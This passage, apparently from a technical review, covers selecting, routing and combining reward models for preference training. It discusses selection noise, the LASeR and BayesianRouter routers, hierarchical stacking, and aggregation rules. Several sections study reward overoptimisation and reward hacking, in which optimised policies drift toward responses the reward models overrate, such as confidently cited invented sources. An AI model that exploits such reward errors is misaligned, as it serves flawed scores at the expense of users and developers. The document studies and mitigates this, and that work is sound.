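Selection is also unstable when the candidates are close in accuracy. Suppose one candidate is 71% accurate, another is 70%, and exactly one of them is right on a fifth of comparisons. In a test on 500 comparisons, the worse candidate scores higher about 30% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 5,400 comparisons. Two candidates with almost equal accuracy may still produce quite different policies. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models, for example, picked different responses from the same 16.

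The winner's score is also misleading, because it tends to be too high. Suppose 20 candidates are all 70% accurate and the developer tests each on 500 comparisons. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 results is on average 1.87 standard errors too high, so the best candidate appears to be about 74% accurate. Best-of-n sampling inflates the winning response's score in the same way, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to have a positive error.

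In practice, testing all the candidates on the same comparisons makes their errors correlated, which reduces the inflation. With a correlation of 0.5, the best apparent accuracy would be just under 73%. More data also reduces the inflation. With 5,000 comparisons and independent errors, the best apparent accuracy would be about 71%.

Real candidates also differ in quality, so the winner is usually somewhat better than average. If their true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner on 500 comparisons scores about 4.3 points above average, but its true accuracy is only about 0.8 points above average.

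This inflation matters most when the developer compares selection with averaging. An equal-weight average with a true accuracy of 72% would beat all 20 candidates in the first example, but it would look worse than the winner, whose apparent accuracy is 74%. Retesting the selected model on fresh comparisons corrects this. A developer can also select by the quality of the policy each candidate produces, but the best score from several noisy policy evaluations is inflated too.

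Philosophers face a similar choice when they are unsure which moral theory is right. In 2014, Gustafsson and Torpman defended My Favourite Theory, the rule of acting on the theory one finds most credible. Like selection, it needs no common scale, which helps because moral theories typically don't specify how their units of value compare. A common objection is that the rule's recommendation depends on how one counts theories. In an example by MacAskill, someone is almost certain of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, but splits that credence among many versions, each less credible to them than utilitarianism. Under the rule, they must follow utilitarianism even when all the versions of prioritarianism agree on something else. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that if the versions intuitively belong together, that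 intuition provides a way to count them. But he now rejects the rule for another reason. Suppose someone finds two theories equally credible, and news will soon raise their credence in one of them to 60%. They will then choose between an act worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and an act worth 4 on both. The rule always picks the first act. Whichever theory is true, this plan has an expected value of 0.6 · 5 + 0.4 · 1 = 3.4, so it is worse on both theories than always picking the second act, which is worth 4.

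Adding near-copies of a reward model can lower or raise the chance that one of them is selected, depending on the selection rule. Suppose a developer has 60% credence in Candidate 1 and 40% in Candidate 2, and selects the model with the highest credence. If the developer divides the 60% evenly among ten retrained copies of Candidate 1, each has only 6%, and the developer selects Candidate 2. If the developer selects by held-out accuracy instead, the copies make Candidate 1 more likely to be selected, because any of the ten could score well by luck.

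### Routing by batch

A router tries to keep the advantages of a single model while using each candidate where it is strongest. Most of the experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of its own responses. The reward model only has to pick the better response in each pair, so neither the constant nor the spread of its scores matters. The loss for a pair is

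−log σ(β · m),

where m is the increase in the preferred response's log-probability, relative to a reference policy, minus the increase for the other response. A low loss means that the policy has moved towards the reward model's choice.

Nguyen and colleagues' router, LASeR, treats the choice of reward model as a bandit problem. In such a problem, someone repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines, and sees only the payoff of the option they picked. They have to balance using the option that looks best against trying the others. Training repeats four steps:

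1. The policy converts each prompt in a batch of 16 into a vector, and the router averages these vectors into one, c.
2. For each candidate k, the router computes c·θ_k + α√(cᵀA_k⁻¹c) and picks the candidate with the highest result. The first term predicts the payoff from earlier batches. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the router uses the candidate on similar prompts.
3. The selected candidate scores the policy's responses, 30 per prompt. The policy then trains on pairs of these responses.
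4. The router takes the negative of the training loss as the payoff, rescales it to lie between 0 and 1, and updates θ_k and A_k for the selected candidate.

Llama-3-8B reached an average accuracy of 76.32% on three reasoning tests when trained with LASeR, 75.13% with the best single reward model, and 74.87% with the reward model ranked highest on the leaderboard. Training only on the pairs where the candidate reward models agreed most gave 75.41%, and averaging their scores gave 73.65%. Nguyen and colleagues note that averaging is sensitive to differences in the level of the models' scores, so it may do better when those differences are removed.

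They repeated the strongest comparisons with five random seeds. On grade-school maths problems, LASeR led the leaderboard's top model by 1.85 points, with standard deviations below 0.3 for both. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it led the agreement rule by only 0.25 points, and the standard deviations were at least that large.

The router's choices look sensible. On maths prompts from real users, it used the Qwen-based model about half the time, and on creative prompts it used the OLMo and Eurus models more. It learned this without using the leaderboard, but Nguyen and colleagues helped it by putting only one category of prompt in each batch.

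### Routing by comparison

Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, object that prompts in the same batch may need different reward models. LASeR's selection rule also starts with no knowledge of the candidates' strengths, and they found that it often settled on one candidate after a few batches. Their alternative, BayesianRouter, learns those strengths before training starts and picks a candidate for each pair of responses.

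In the offline stage, they ran four reward models on 50,402 labelled pairs and recorded which ones agreed with the label. A small language model converts each pair, including the prompt, into a vector h. Each candidate n also gets a vector E_n, and whenever candidate n was right and candidate m was wrong, training raises

σ(h·E_n − h·E_m).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with reward models as the competitors instead of responses. A second part of the network learns to predict whether each reward model will be right, which uses the pairs where they all agreed.

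The online stage uses Thompson sampling. The router keeps a normal distribution over a weight vector w_n for each candidate, initially centred on E_n. For each new pair, it draws one w_n per candidate and picks the candidate with the highest h·w_n. A candidate whose weights are uncertain sometimes gets a high value, so the router keeps trying it. The router then scores its choice by subtracting the loss on this pair from the batch's average training loss and rescaling the result to lie between 0 and 1. It uses this score to update the selected candidate's distribution.

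Wu and Lu trained policies with each method. The first two columns of results are win rates against the starting policy, in percent, as judged by GPT-4, and the last two are accuracies on maths problems (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU):

| Method | AlpacaEval-2 | Arena-Hard (chat) | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesianRouter | 63.23 | 66.20 | 75.66 | 57.39 |
| Best single model for each test | 61.86 | 64.80 | 74.53 | 57.03 |
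| Disagreement weighting | 61.74 | 63.60 | 74.30 | 56.43 |
| Offline stage only | 61.61 | 64.40 | 74.68 | 56.85 |
| Online stage only | 60.99 | 63.20 | 74.37 | 56.64 |
| Majority vote | 60.75 | 63.40 | 74.22 | 56.71 |
| LASeR | 60.50 | 62.40 | 74.00 | 56.35 |
| Random choice | 58.39 | 61.20 | 73.46 | 56.07 |

Disagreement weighting gives a pair less influence on training when fewer candidates side with the majority. BayesianRouter did best on every test, but its leads over the best single model are small. On AlpacaEval-2, its lead is 1.37 points, while the choice of 805 prompts alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.7 points. On MMLU, its lead is about ten questions out of 2,809. Wu and Lu report no error bars, so it is unclear how much repeating the training would change the results.

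LASeR finished below the best individual reward model in Wu and Lu's comparison, although it beat every individual reward model on Nguyen and colleagues' reasoning tests. The two studies used different candidates, and one of Wu and Lu's had the best or second-best result on every test in the table, which left less for a router to gain.

Picking a different reward model for each comparison can produce labels that form a cycle, which no single score can reproduce. DPO can still train on such labels, but best-of-n sampling needs one ranking, so a router for best-of-n should pick one reward model for all the responses to a prompt.

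### Does the router pick the right model?

Policy results depend on much besides the router, so Wu and Lu also measured how often each method picked the response marked as better in labelled pairs. The first test set came from the same source as some of the router's training data, and the second, from RewardBench 2, did not:

| Method | Same source | Different source |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 81.43% | 87.65% |
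| Majority vote | 83.17% | 85.64% |
| Offline router | 90.31% | 87.92% |

The router gained almost 9 points on familiar data but 0.27 points on unfamiliar data, or about 8 of 2,939 pairs. The full BayesianRouter reached 88.23% on the unfamiliar data, getting about 9 more pairs right than the router. Majority voting did worse than the best single model because weaker models can outvote it.

Wu and Lu trained their router on about 50,000 labelled pairs and kept the reward models fixed. The large gain on familiar data doesn't show that routing is the best use of those labels. A fairer comparison would be with the best single model, fine-tuned on the same pairs. In the chatbot-vote experiments by Zhang and colleagues, most of the improvement came from this kind of adaptation and little from adding more reward models.

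Wu and Lu also removed every pair that all four candidates got wrong. This is fair for comparing the methods, since any router or vote that relies on these candidates must fail on such a pair, but it raises every reported accuracy. If all four candidates were wrong on a tenth of the original pairs, a reported accuracy of 88% would be about 79% on the full set. In real training nobody can filter out these pairs, so the policy learns from the wrong labels. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for LASeR, which needs at least one candidate that agrees with human judgement on each prompt.

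The payoff used in online learning is another weakness, because it is based on the policy's training loss, which doesn't measure whether a label is correct. Suppose β is 1 and earlier training has moved the policy towards response A by a margin of 1. A label in favour of A then has a loss of 0.31, and a label in favour of B has a loss of 1.31. A reward model that disagrees with the policy therefore gets a lower payoff than one that agrees with it, even if the disagreement is right. A reward model that always preferred the longer response would probably get high payoffs too, because that pattern is easy to learn.

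Nguyen and colleagues defend this payoff by arguing that a low loss signals clear and consistent feedback, and that a policy in this kind of training can usually already tell good responses from bad ones to some extent. They also tried a payoff based on whether the preferred response had the correct final answer and the other did not. Its average accuracy was 73.87%, compared with about 76.3% for the loss, possibly because the correctness payoff is zero whenever both responses are right or both are wrong. They also warn that a bandit could wrongly favour a reward model built on the same language model as the policy, a mistake one would expect from a payoff based on agreement.

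In Wu and Lu's labelling test on unfamiliar data, the online stage alone picked the better response 85.68% of the time and LASeR 85.54%. Both were only about a point above random routing (84.48%) and below the best single model. This is partly because some pairs are easier to learn than others, whichever candidate labels them. When Wu and Lu compared the selected candidate's loss with the average loss over all the candidates on the same pair, accuracy rose to 87.72%. But that requires running every candidate, which removes the saving in computation, and the result is only about two pairs out of 2,939 better than always using the best model.

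A language model can also do the routing. In their RewardBench 2 experiment, Feng and colleagues gave an agent the prompt, the responses and descriptions of the 50 reward models, and had it choose which reward model to use. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, the chosen model passed on 90.44% of prompts, compared with 87.19% for the best single model and 93.47% for a perfect router. The agent closed about half the gap between those two, but its lead over the best single model is only about 13 prompts. With the older GPT-4o, the pass rate was 88.19%.

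Feng and colleagues also trained policies with a fuller version of the system, which can download new reward models and write programs that check answers to maths and coding problems. Picking among these tools at random made the policies worse on almost every test, so matching the tool to the prompt matters. But removing the checking programs also caused large drops in maths and coding performance. Much of the benefit therefore came from having exact checks.

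A developer who has many labelled comparisons for prompts like those they will train on has some reason to try a router. Without such data, using the best single candidate is simpler and, on this evidence, works about as well.

### Weights that vary by prompt

Hierarchical stacking is a middle course between using one set of weights everywhere and picking a single candidate for each prompt. Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, let the stacking weights depend on the input:

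p(y | x) = Σ w_k(x) · p_k(y | x).

Suppose 80% of raters prefer the brief answer to factual questions, but only 20% prefer it for essays, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. Each of the two candidates from the running example is then exactly right about one kind of prompt. As before, selecting either one for all prompts gives a log loss of 0.916 nats per comparison, and ordinary stacking gives 0.693. If the weights can depend on the kind of prompt, all the weight can go to the right candidate for each, which gives 0.500, the lowest loss possible here.

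A model that is worse overall may still deserve weight on some inputs. In an example by Yao, Pirš and colleagues, an input x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is also the true probability of an event. One model always predicts 50%, and the other predicts √x. The second has the better average log score, −0.58 compared with −0.69, but the first is better when x is between about 0.25 and 0.67.

They also prove that if one model does much better than the others on most data points, though not always the same model, then each model's ordinary stacking weight is roughly the share of data points on which it is the best. Letting the weights vary by input helps most in this same situation, provided the best model can be predicted from the input. It would help little with two reward models that differ only in their random seeds.

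Fitting separate weights for different prompts risks overfitting. In the original running example, with evenly split raters, the weight on Candidate 1 has a standard error of 0.08 with 100 comparisons but 0.26 with ten. A developer who fits separate weights for each of many small topics will therefore get mostly noise. In the extreme case, the weights can differ for every comparison, and the best fit always uses whichever candidate favoured the response the rater chose. The log loss then appears to be 0.22 nats, even though no forecast can have an expected loss below 0.693. Routers can overfit in the same way when their training data has one label per pair, because a candidate can match the label on an evenly split pair by luck.

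Hierarchical stacking limits this by pulling the weights for each group towards a common average. For prompts in group j, it sets

w_jk = exp(α_jk) / Σ_l exp(α_jl), with α_jk drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k.

The last candidate's α is fixed at zero, because only the differences between the candidates' α values affect the weights. If every σ_k is close to zero, all the groups share the same weights, as in ordinary stacking, and if every σ_k is very large, each group's weights are estimated separately. The method estimates σ_k from the data, so the weights for a group with few comparisons stay near the average unless the group's evidence is strong. Yao, Pirš and colleagues draw many samples of the weights and average them, because the posterior density is infinite where every σ_k is zero and maximising it therefore doesn't work.

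The weights can also depend on continuous features, such as the length of the prompt. Yao, Pirš and colleagues recommend using only a few, without interactions between them. To find promising features, they suggest taking the difference between two candidates' log scores on each comparison and plotting it against each feature. If some groups are known to be alike, the prior can correlate their weights. Yao, Pirš and colleagues did this for demographically similar states in a US election forecast.

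The weights are rarely exactly zero, so the developer still has to run every candidate reward model. A prior that favours sparse weights can force the method to select one model within each group, which makes it a conservative router.

The developer should refit such weights for use in an averaged reward, Σ w_k(x) · r_k(x, y), as with ordinary stacking. The weights should depend only on the prompt. If they varied with the response, the constants C_k(x) would no longer cancel, and the policy could raise its score by writing responses that shift weight to a candidate that gives higher scores.

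With hierarchical stacking, the weights for each group of prompts remain valid when the mix of prompts changes. If the comparisons are mostly factual questions and the users mostly want essays, ordinary stacking would need refitting, but hierarchical stacking would not. This holds only if everything else within each group stays the same, including the kind of responses that raters compare. Training changes the policy's responses, so weights that were right for essays before training may be wrong for the essays it writes afterwards.

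## Why weights that predict preferences well can give a bad training objective

Credence weights, stacking weights and validation accuracy all depend on how well a reward model does on the responses in a dataset, so they hardly reflect its errors on responses that are rare in that dataset but that optimisation would make common.

### One flawed response in a thousand

Suppose that about one in 1,000 of the starting policy's responses is flawed in a particular way, such as confidently citing invented sources. These flawed responses have a true reward of −5. The true rewards of the other, ordinary responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer has two candidates:

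- The precise model's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward on ordinary responses, but it gives flawed responses a score of 5.
- The noisy model's correlation is only 0.7, but it correctly gives flawed responses a score of −5.

Ordinary responses that either model scores at s have an average true reward of s. On these responses, the noisy model's scores are a blurred version of the precise model's, so they add no information.

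If raters compare random pairs of the starting policy's responses, only about one comparison in 500 includes a flawed response. The precise model ranks 85% of pairs correctly and the noisy model 75%. If the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the precise model's log score is better by about 0.04 nats per comparison, even counting its large losses on comparisons with flawed responses. After 1,000 comparisons, the typical credence odds in its favour are about 10^18 to 1. The precise model is also the one chosen when selecting by accuracy, and its fitted weight in an averaged reward is 0.78, compared with 0.22 for the noisy model.

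The last two columns of this table give the average true reward of the response that best-of-n sampling returns under each model:

| n | Prompts with a flawed response among the n | Precise model | Noisy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.48 | 1.24 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 1.68 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.57 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.09 | 2.27 |

The precise model is the better choice up to about n = 70. Beyond that, best-of-n draws a flawed response too often, and the precise model picks it whenever it appears. At n = 1,000, the average score of the chosen responses has risen to 4.2, while their true reward is far below that of an unselected response. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because the precise model is the better predictor on them.

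### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to this pattern in 2022, using a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and smaller reward models trained on up to 90,000 of its comparisons. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward was close to

d · (a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d · (a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

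where a and b are constants for each reward model and method. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. The formula peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, so four times the KL divergence of the peak wipes out the whole gain.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes of the gap between score and true reward. The first is noise. If a score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, the true reward of the chosen responses rises half as fast as their scores but never falls. The noisy model behaves this way. The second cause is that optimisation reaches responses unlike those in the training data, for which a high score no longer indicates a good response. Gao and colleagues think this is mainly responsible for the fall in true reward.

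They also guessed that two reward models with equal validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or the amount of training data, and their best-of-1,000 results gave weak evidence for this. But their reward models shared an architecture and a source of labels, so errors on common and rare responses may have shrunk together. There is less reason to expect errors to shrink together in candidates built on different base models or trained on different data.

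### How a smaller β magnifies errors

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the exact effect of an error on the optimal policy. With a KL penalty, training on a score r multiplies the probability of each response by

u(y) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's responses. The average true reward after training is therefore E_ref[u · r*], where E_ref is an average over the starting policy's responses. Since u averages 1 under the starting policy, the gain in true reward is

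E_ref[u · r*] − E_ref[u] · E_ref[r*] = Cov_ref(r*, u).

In words, training raises the true reward if the responses it makes more common tend to be better than average.

Now write the score as r = r* + δ, where δ is the candidate's error on each response, and let π* be the policy that training on the true reward would give at the same β. Training on r instead multiplies the probabilities under π* by

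v(y) = exp(δ(x, y)/β) / E_π*[exp(δ/β)],

so the loss in true reward is −Cov_π*(r*, v). An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels out. The loss is large when the candidate overrates bad responses, because v is then highest where r* is lowest.

The error enters through exp(δ/β), so halving β squares the factor by which it distorts the odds between two responses. The precise model overrates flawed responses by 10 points. Relative to ordinary responses with no error, this multiplies their odds by about 150 at β = 2, by 22,000 at β = 1 and by nearly 500 million at β = 0.5. The optimal policies then do as follows:

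| β | Flawed responses, precise model | True reward, precise model | True reward, noisy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 9.0% | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 81% | −3.77 | 0.98 |

As β shrinks, the distortion factor grows exponentially, but the loss levels off once nearly all the responses are flawed, though Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss itself as growing exponentially. They didn't test the result experimentally, since they regard overoptimisation as well established.

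### Choosing weights by the value of the policy

The covariance identity lets a developer compare candidates without training a policy on each one. The developer samples N responses per prompt from the starting policy and gets a trusted score r* for each, for example from experts or a much stronger reward model. The estimated true reward after training on a candidate is then a weighted average of the trusted scores:

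Σ ω_i · r*(x, y_i), with ω_i = exp(r(x, y_i)/β) / Σ_j exp(r(x, y_j)/β).

Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest this as a way to select a reward model. It works equally well for weight vectors, with Σ w_k r_k in place of r. The trusted scores and the candidates' scores stay the same, so testing another set of weights takes only arithmetic.

A similar shortcut works for best-of-n. The developer sorts the N responses from the lowest candidate score to the highest. The response in position i has the highest candidate score in a random subset of size n with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the trusted scores with these probabilities as weights gives the expected trusted score of best-of-n for every n up to N.

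Choosing weights this way can matter a lot. In the rare-response example, weights of 0.78 and 0.22 give flawed responses a combined score of 2.8, slightly higher than the typical score of the best of 1,000 ordinary responses. Best-of-1,000 therefore returns a flawed response on 44% of prompts, and the average true reward is about −0.5. With weights of 0.70 and 0.30, flawed responses score 2.0 and are almost never selected, and the average true reward is 2.87, higher than with either model alone. The second set of weights predicts choices worse by only 0.0004 nats per comparison, a difference too small for any realistic test set to detect.

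The identity works for any measure of quality, so a developer without trusted scores could ask raters whether each sampled response beats a reference response and use their answers to estimate the trained policy's win rate. Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that a win rate can hide how bad a response is. A response that begins with a refusal and then gives harmful instructions may beat one that gives them without refusing, but both are unsafe.

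The developer should compare weight vectors at the same KL divergence instead of the same β, because changing the weights can change the spread of the combined score. The same samples give an estimate of the KL divergence, Σ ω_i · log(N·ω_i). The developer should then retest the best weights on fresh prompts, as with a selected reward model.

### Why the estimate fails at small β

At small β, a few of the highest-scoring responses get nearly all the weight ω_i. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, N samples are equivalent to about N · exp(−1/β²) equally weighted ones. For 10,000 samples, that is about 3,700 at β = 1, about 180 at β = 0.5, and about one at β = 1/3. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough in their two tasks, summarisation and safety, but that small β required more.

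Rare flaws make the estimate too optimistic as well as noisy. With 100 samples per prompt, about 90% of prompts have no flawed response in the sample, so their estimates can't include one. At β = 0.5, the precise model's policy would appear to give flawed responses about 9% of the time, when the real figure is 81%. The KL estimate is similarly limited to at most log N, or 4.6 nats for 100 samples. A developer who plans to optimise harder than the samples can represent should also collect trusted scores for responses from partly optimised policies.

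The estimate also describes the optimal policy for a given β, which real training may not reach. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n came close to the highest possible score at each KL divergence, but three common training methods, including DPO, fell well short. Two candidates could therefore rank differently after training than they do in the estimate.

### Does accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

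In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimising a policy against it. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold model for the other nine. They optimised policies against those nine and measured each policy's gain in gold reward as a share of the gain from optimising directly against the gold model.

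More accurate reward models usually gave better policies. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, run without a KL penalty. But reward models with similar accuracy sometimes gave quite different policies. Accuracy may also predict policy quality better among these ten reward models than it would among real candidates, because the ten differed mainly in the amount of label noise.

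Wen and colleagues also looked for better tests. Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from about 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69 for most measures. Expected calibration error was almost useless, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. The most informative comparisons were between middling and poor responses for best-of-n, and between very good and middling responses for PPO, probably because PPO optimised harder and reached better responses.

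*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a perfectly accurate reward model can be bad for training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also needs gaps between them. If a policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score, training changes the policy slowly. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores among the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Cutting V by a factor of eight therefore doubles this lower bound on the time.

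In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues put six reward models on the same overall scale and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on each. One was the gold model with its scores squeezed together, so it ranked every pair correctly but had the lowest variance. The gold reward rose much more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy (here measured on both the policy's own and other responses) had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as typical, because there were only six reward models and one was built to be accurate but produce slow learning. With longer training, inaccurate reward models stopped helping sooner and sometimes lowered the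 gold reward. Variance is therefore a better guide to how fast the policy learns than to the gold reward it eventually reaches. This role for variance doesn't extend to best-of-n, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

The source of the test responses mattered too. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on pairs from the starting policy and another only on pairs from a public dataset. The second was more accurate on the public dataset (76% versus 63%) but less accurate on the policy's own responses (59% versus 66%). Reward models like the second did badly when used to train the policy, so a developer who selected by accuracy on the public dataset would have chosen the wrong one.

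Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from testing on responses from the policy they were optimising. This may be because their candidate reward models varied in label noise, which reduces accuracy on all kinds of response, while Razin and colleagues' varied in the responses they had learned from. Testing on the policy's own responses is therefore most useful when the candidates come from different datasets.

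### What averaging does to the gaps between scores

Averaging tends to shrink the gaps between scores, because the candidates' disagreements partly cancel. If K candidates each have a standard deviation of s within a prompt and every pair has a correlation of c, the standard deviation of their average is

s · √((1 + (K − 1)·c)/K).

With four candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the average's spread is 0.79·s. Razin and colleagues' lower bound on training time then rises by a modest 17% or so. Training on the average at a fixed β is also like training on a single candidate with a 26% higher β, so the average can seem safer in a fixed-β test unless the developer rescales it to the original spread.

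Rescaling doesn't restore a gap that averaging has reduced to zero. In the running example, the two candidates' preferences cancel exactly, so the average doesn't push the policy toward or away from brief answers. The developer may want this where the candidates disagree about which response is better, since training then changes the policy mainly where they agree.

Averaging can also help learning. Razin and colleagues point out that combining several reward models makes it less likely that all the responses to a prompt get nearly the same score. If one model gives the responses similar scores, another may separate them clearly, and the average keeps part of that difference.

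### How far to optimise

In the rare-response example, the precise model is a good choice at n = 16 and a terrible one at n = 1,000, so the developer has to choose the reward model and the amount of optimisation together.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives a reason not to increase n indefinitely. It proves that in some cases best-of-n falls short of a good policy by at least about 0.17 · ε · √n, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses. The average error can be small even if the reward model makes large errors on a few responses. The precise model's error of 10 on one response in 1,000 adds only 0.1 to its mean squared error, less than the 0.19 from ordinary responses.

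The decline also occurs when the true reward is whether an answer is correct. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that the accuracy of standard best-of-n on grade-school maths problems rose and then fell as n increased.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the point where the true reward peaks. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, finds this point using responses that have both a reward model's score and a true score. The algorithm relies on the paper's theorem that the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows.

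The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses whose scores are between the 50th and 60th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of 0.10 at n = 1, 0.11 at n = 2, 0.02 at n = 10 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so the average rises, falls and rises again. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if the average true reward at each score changes direction at most once as the score increases. To be safe, a developer should check the whole range of n they might use instead of stopping at the first decline.

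Khalaf and colleagues also recommend a softer version of best-of-n, which picks one of the n responses with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). A smaller λ gives less optimisation for the same n. The developer can therefore adjust the amount of optimisation gradually, but has two settings to tune.

The right amount of optimisation also depends on how much data the reward model has. In full, the limit that Aouad and colleagues derive for the gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

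√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimisation can't increase the gain and may reduce it. They therefore recommend letting K grow with log M. Doubling the number of comparisons would justify about 0.7 nats more, which for best-of-n means roughly doubling n.

This gives a rate of growth but not a starting point, because the exact limit also depends on how much comparisons on one prompt reveal about scores on another, which developers don't know. Aouad and colleagues' guarantee of what is achievable uses roughly half of log M, which would justify only about 40% more samples when the data doubles. Their experiments tested how the peak reward grows with M, using the best n up to 8,192 for each M, but didn't test the recommended budget.

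A KL budget chosen for best-of-n doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. For a given KL divergence, the gold reward was about the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings. The safer approach is to collect trusted scores for responses from several checkpoints during training and keep the checkpoint with the highest average.

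Fresh labels can also move the peak. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the effect of splitting training into k rounds, each with a reward model trained on new comparisons. If the constants stay the same and the distances across rounds add up to d, the final gold reward is b · d · log k higher than with a single round. This offsets part of the decline from unfamiliar responses, but it doesn't recover what is lost to ordinary noise, which is present in every round.

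## Combining scores under optimisation: mean, median, minimum and penalties for disagreement

All the weights discussed so far go into a weighted average of the candidates' scores. That average is the same for a response that three models score at 3, 3 and 3 as for one that they score at 9, 0 and 0, although the second pattern means that at least one model is badly wrong. Other rules take the disagreement into account. Researchers have mainly tested these, usually with equal weights:

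- The mean, r̄ = (1/K) Σ r_k(x, y).
- The median, which is the middle score.
- The minimum, min_k r_k(x, y), also called worst-case optimisation.
- The mean minus a penalty for disagreement, either r̄ − λs² or r̄ − λs, where s² is the variance of the K scores, s is their standard deviation and λ sets the degree of caution.
- Parameter averaging, which averages the networks' parameters instead of their scores and so produces one new reward model.

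The median, the minimum and the penalties require scores with a common zero for each prompt, which the examples below assume. Near-copies of a candidate also affect the rules differently. Exact copies, for example, pull the mean and the median towards that candidate but leave the minimum unchanged.

### What averaging guarantees

Let e_k = r_k − r* be candidate k's error on a response. The error of the mean score is then ē, the average of the e_k. Each e_k equals ē plus the deviation r_k − r̄, and the deviations sum to zero, so squaring and averaging gives

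(1/K) Σ e_k² = ē² + (1/K) Σ (r_k − r̄)².

The squared error of the mean score equals the candidates' average squared error minus the variance of their scores. Whenever the candidates disagree, the mean therefore has a lower squared error than a developer would expect from picking one candidate at random.

The mean of several reward models' scores can be less accurate than the best model's score. If two models have errors of 1 and 5, their mean has an error of 3. Its squared error is 9, compared with 1 for the better model and an average of 13 for a model picked at random. The mean beats both models only if their errors cancel enough, as errors of −3 and 4 do.

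The identity also shows that disagreement measures only the part of the candidates' errors that averaging removes, as Afrin and Shihab point out. Whether it also indicates how much error remains depends on how the errors arise. If one candidate is wrong and the others are right, the remaining squared error is exactly the spread divided by K − 1. The same holds on average if the errors are independent and centred on zero. If all the candidates make the same error, the spread is zero however large that error is.

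### One overrated response

Squared error penalises overrating and underrating equally, but optimisation favours overrated responses. Suppose three models give scores of (2, 2, 2) to response A, which is truly worth 2, and (9, 0, 0) to response B, which is truly worth 0.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 2 | 9 | B |
| Mean | 2 | 3 | B |
| Median | 2 | 0 | A |
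| Minimum | 2 | 0 | A |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 2 | −6 | A |
| Mean − standard deviation | 2 | −1.2 | A |

On B, the models' average squared error is 27 and their spread is 18, so the squared error of their mean score is 27 − 18 = 9. That is a third of what picking one model at random would give on average. Yet the mean chooses the wrong response, while the second or third model alone would have chosen the right one.

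Averaging gives some protection, since one mistaken model among K moves the mean by only 1/K of its error. But training a policy on the mean can push it towards responses where the errors are large enough to matter. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes such policies quickly finding responses that some but not all of the models score too highly.

Response C has scores (9, 9, 0). If its true value is 0, two models are overrating it, and only the minimum and the penalties correctly rank A above C. If its true value is 9, the third model is underrating it, and the minimum and the penalties are wrong to rank A above C. The scores are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the scores can be right both times. Choosing a rule therefore means guessing which kind of mistake is more common among the responses that optimisation finds.

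The penalties can also make a response lose to one that no model scores higher. A response with scores (2, 2, 6) does at least as well as A on every model, but with λ = 0.5 its variance-penalised score is 1.6, so the rule prefers A. This cannot happen with the mean, median or minimum.

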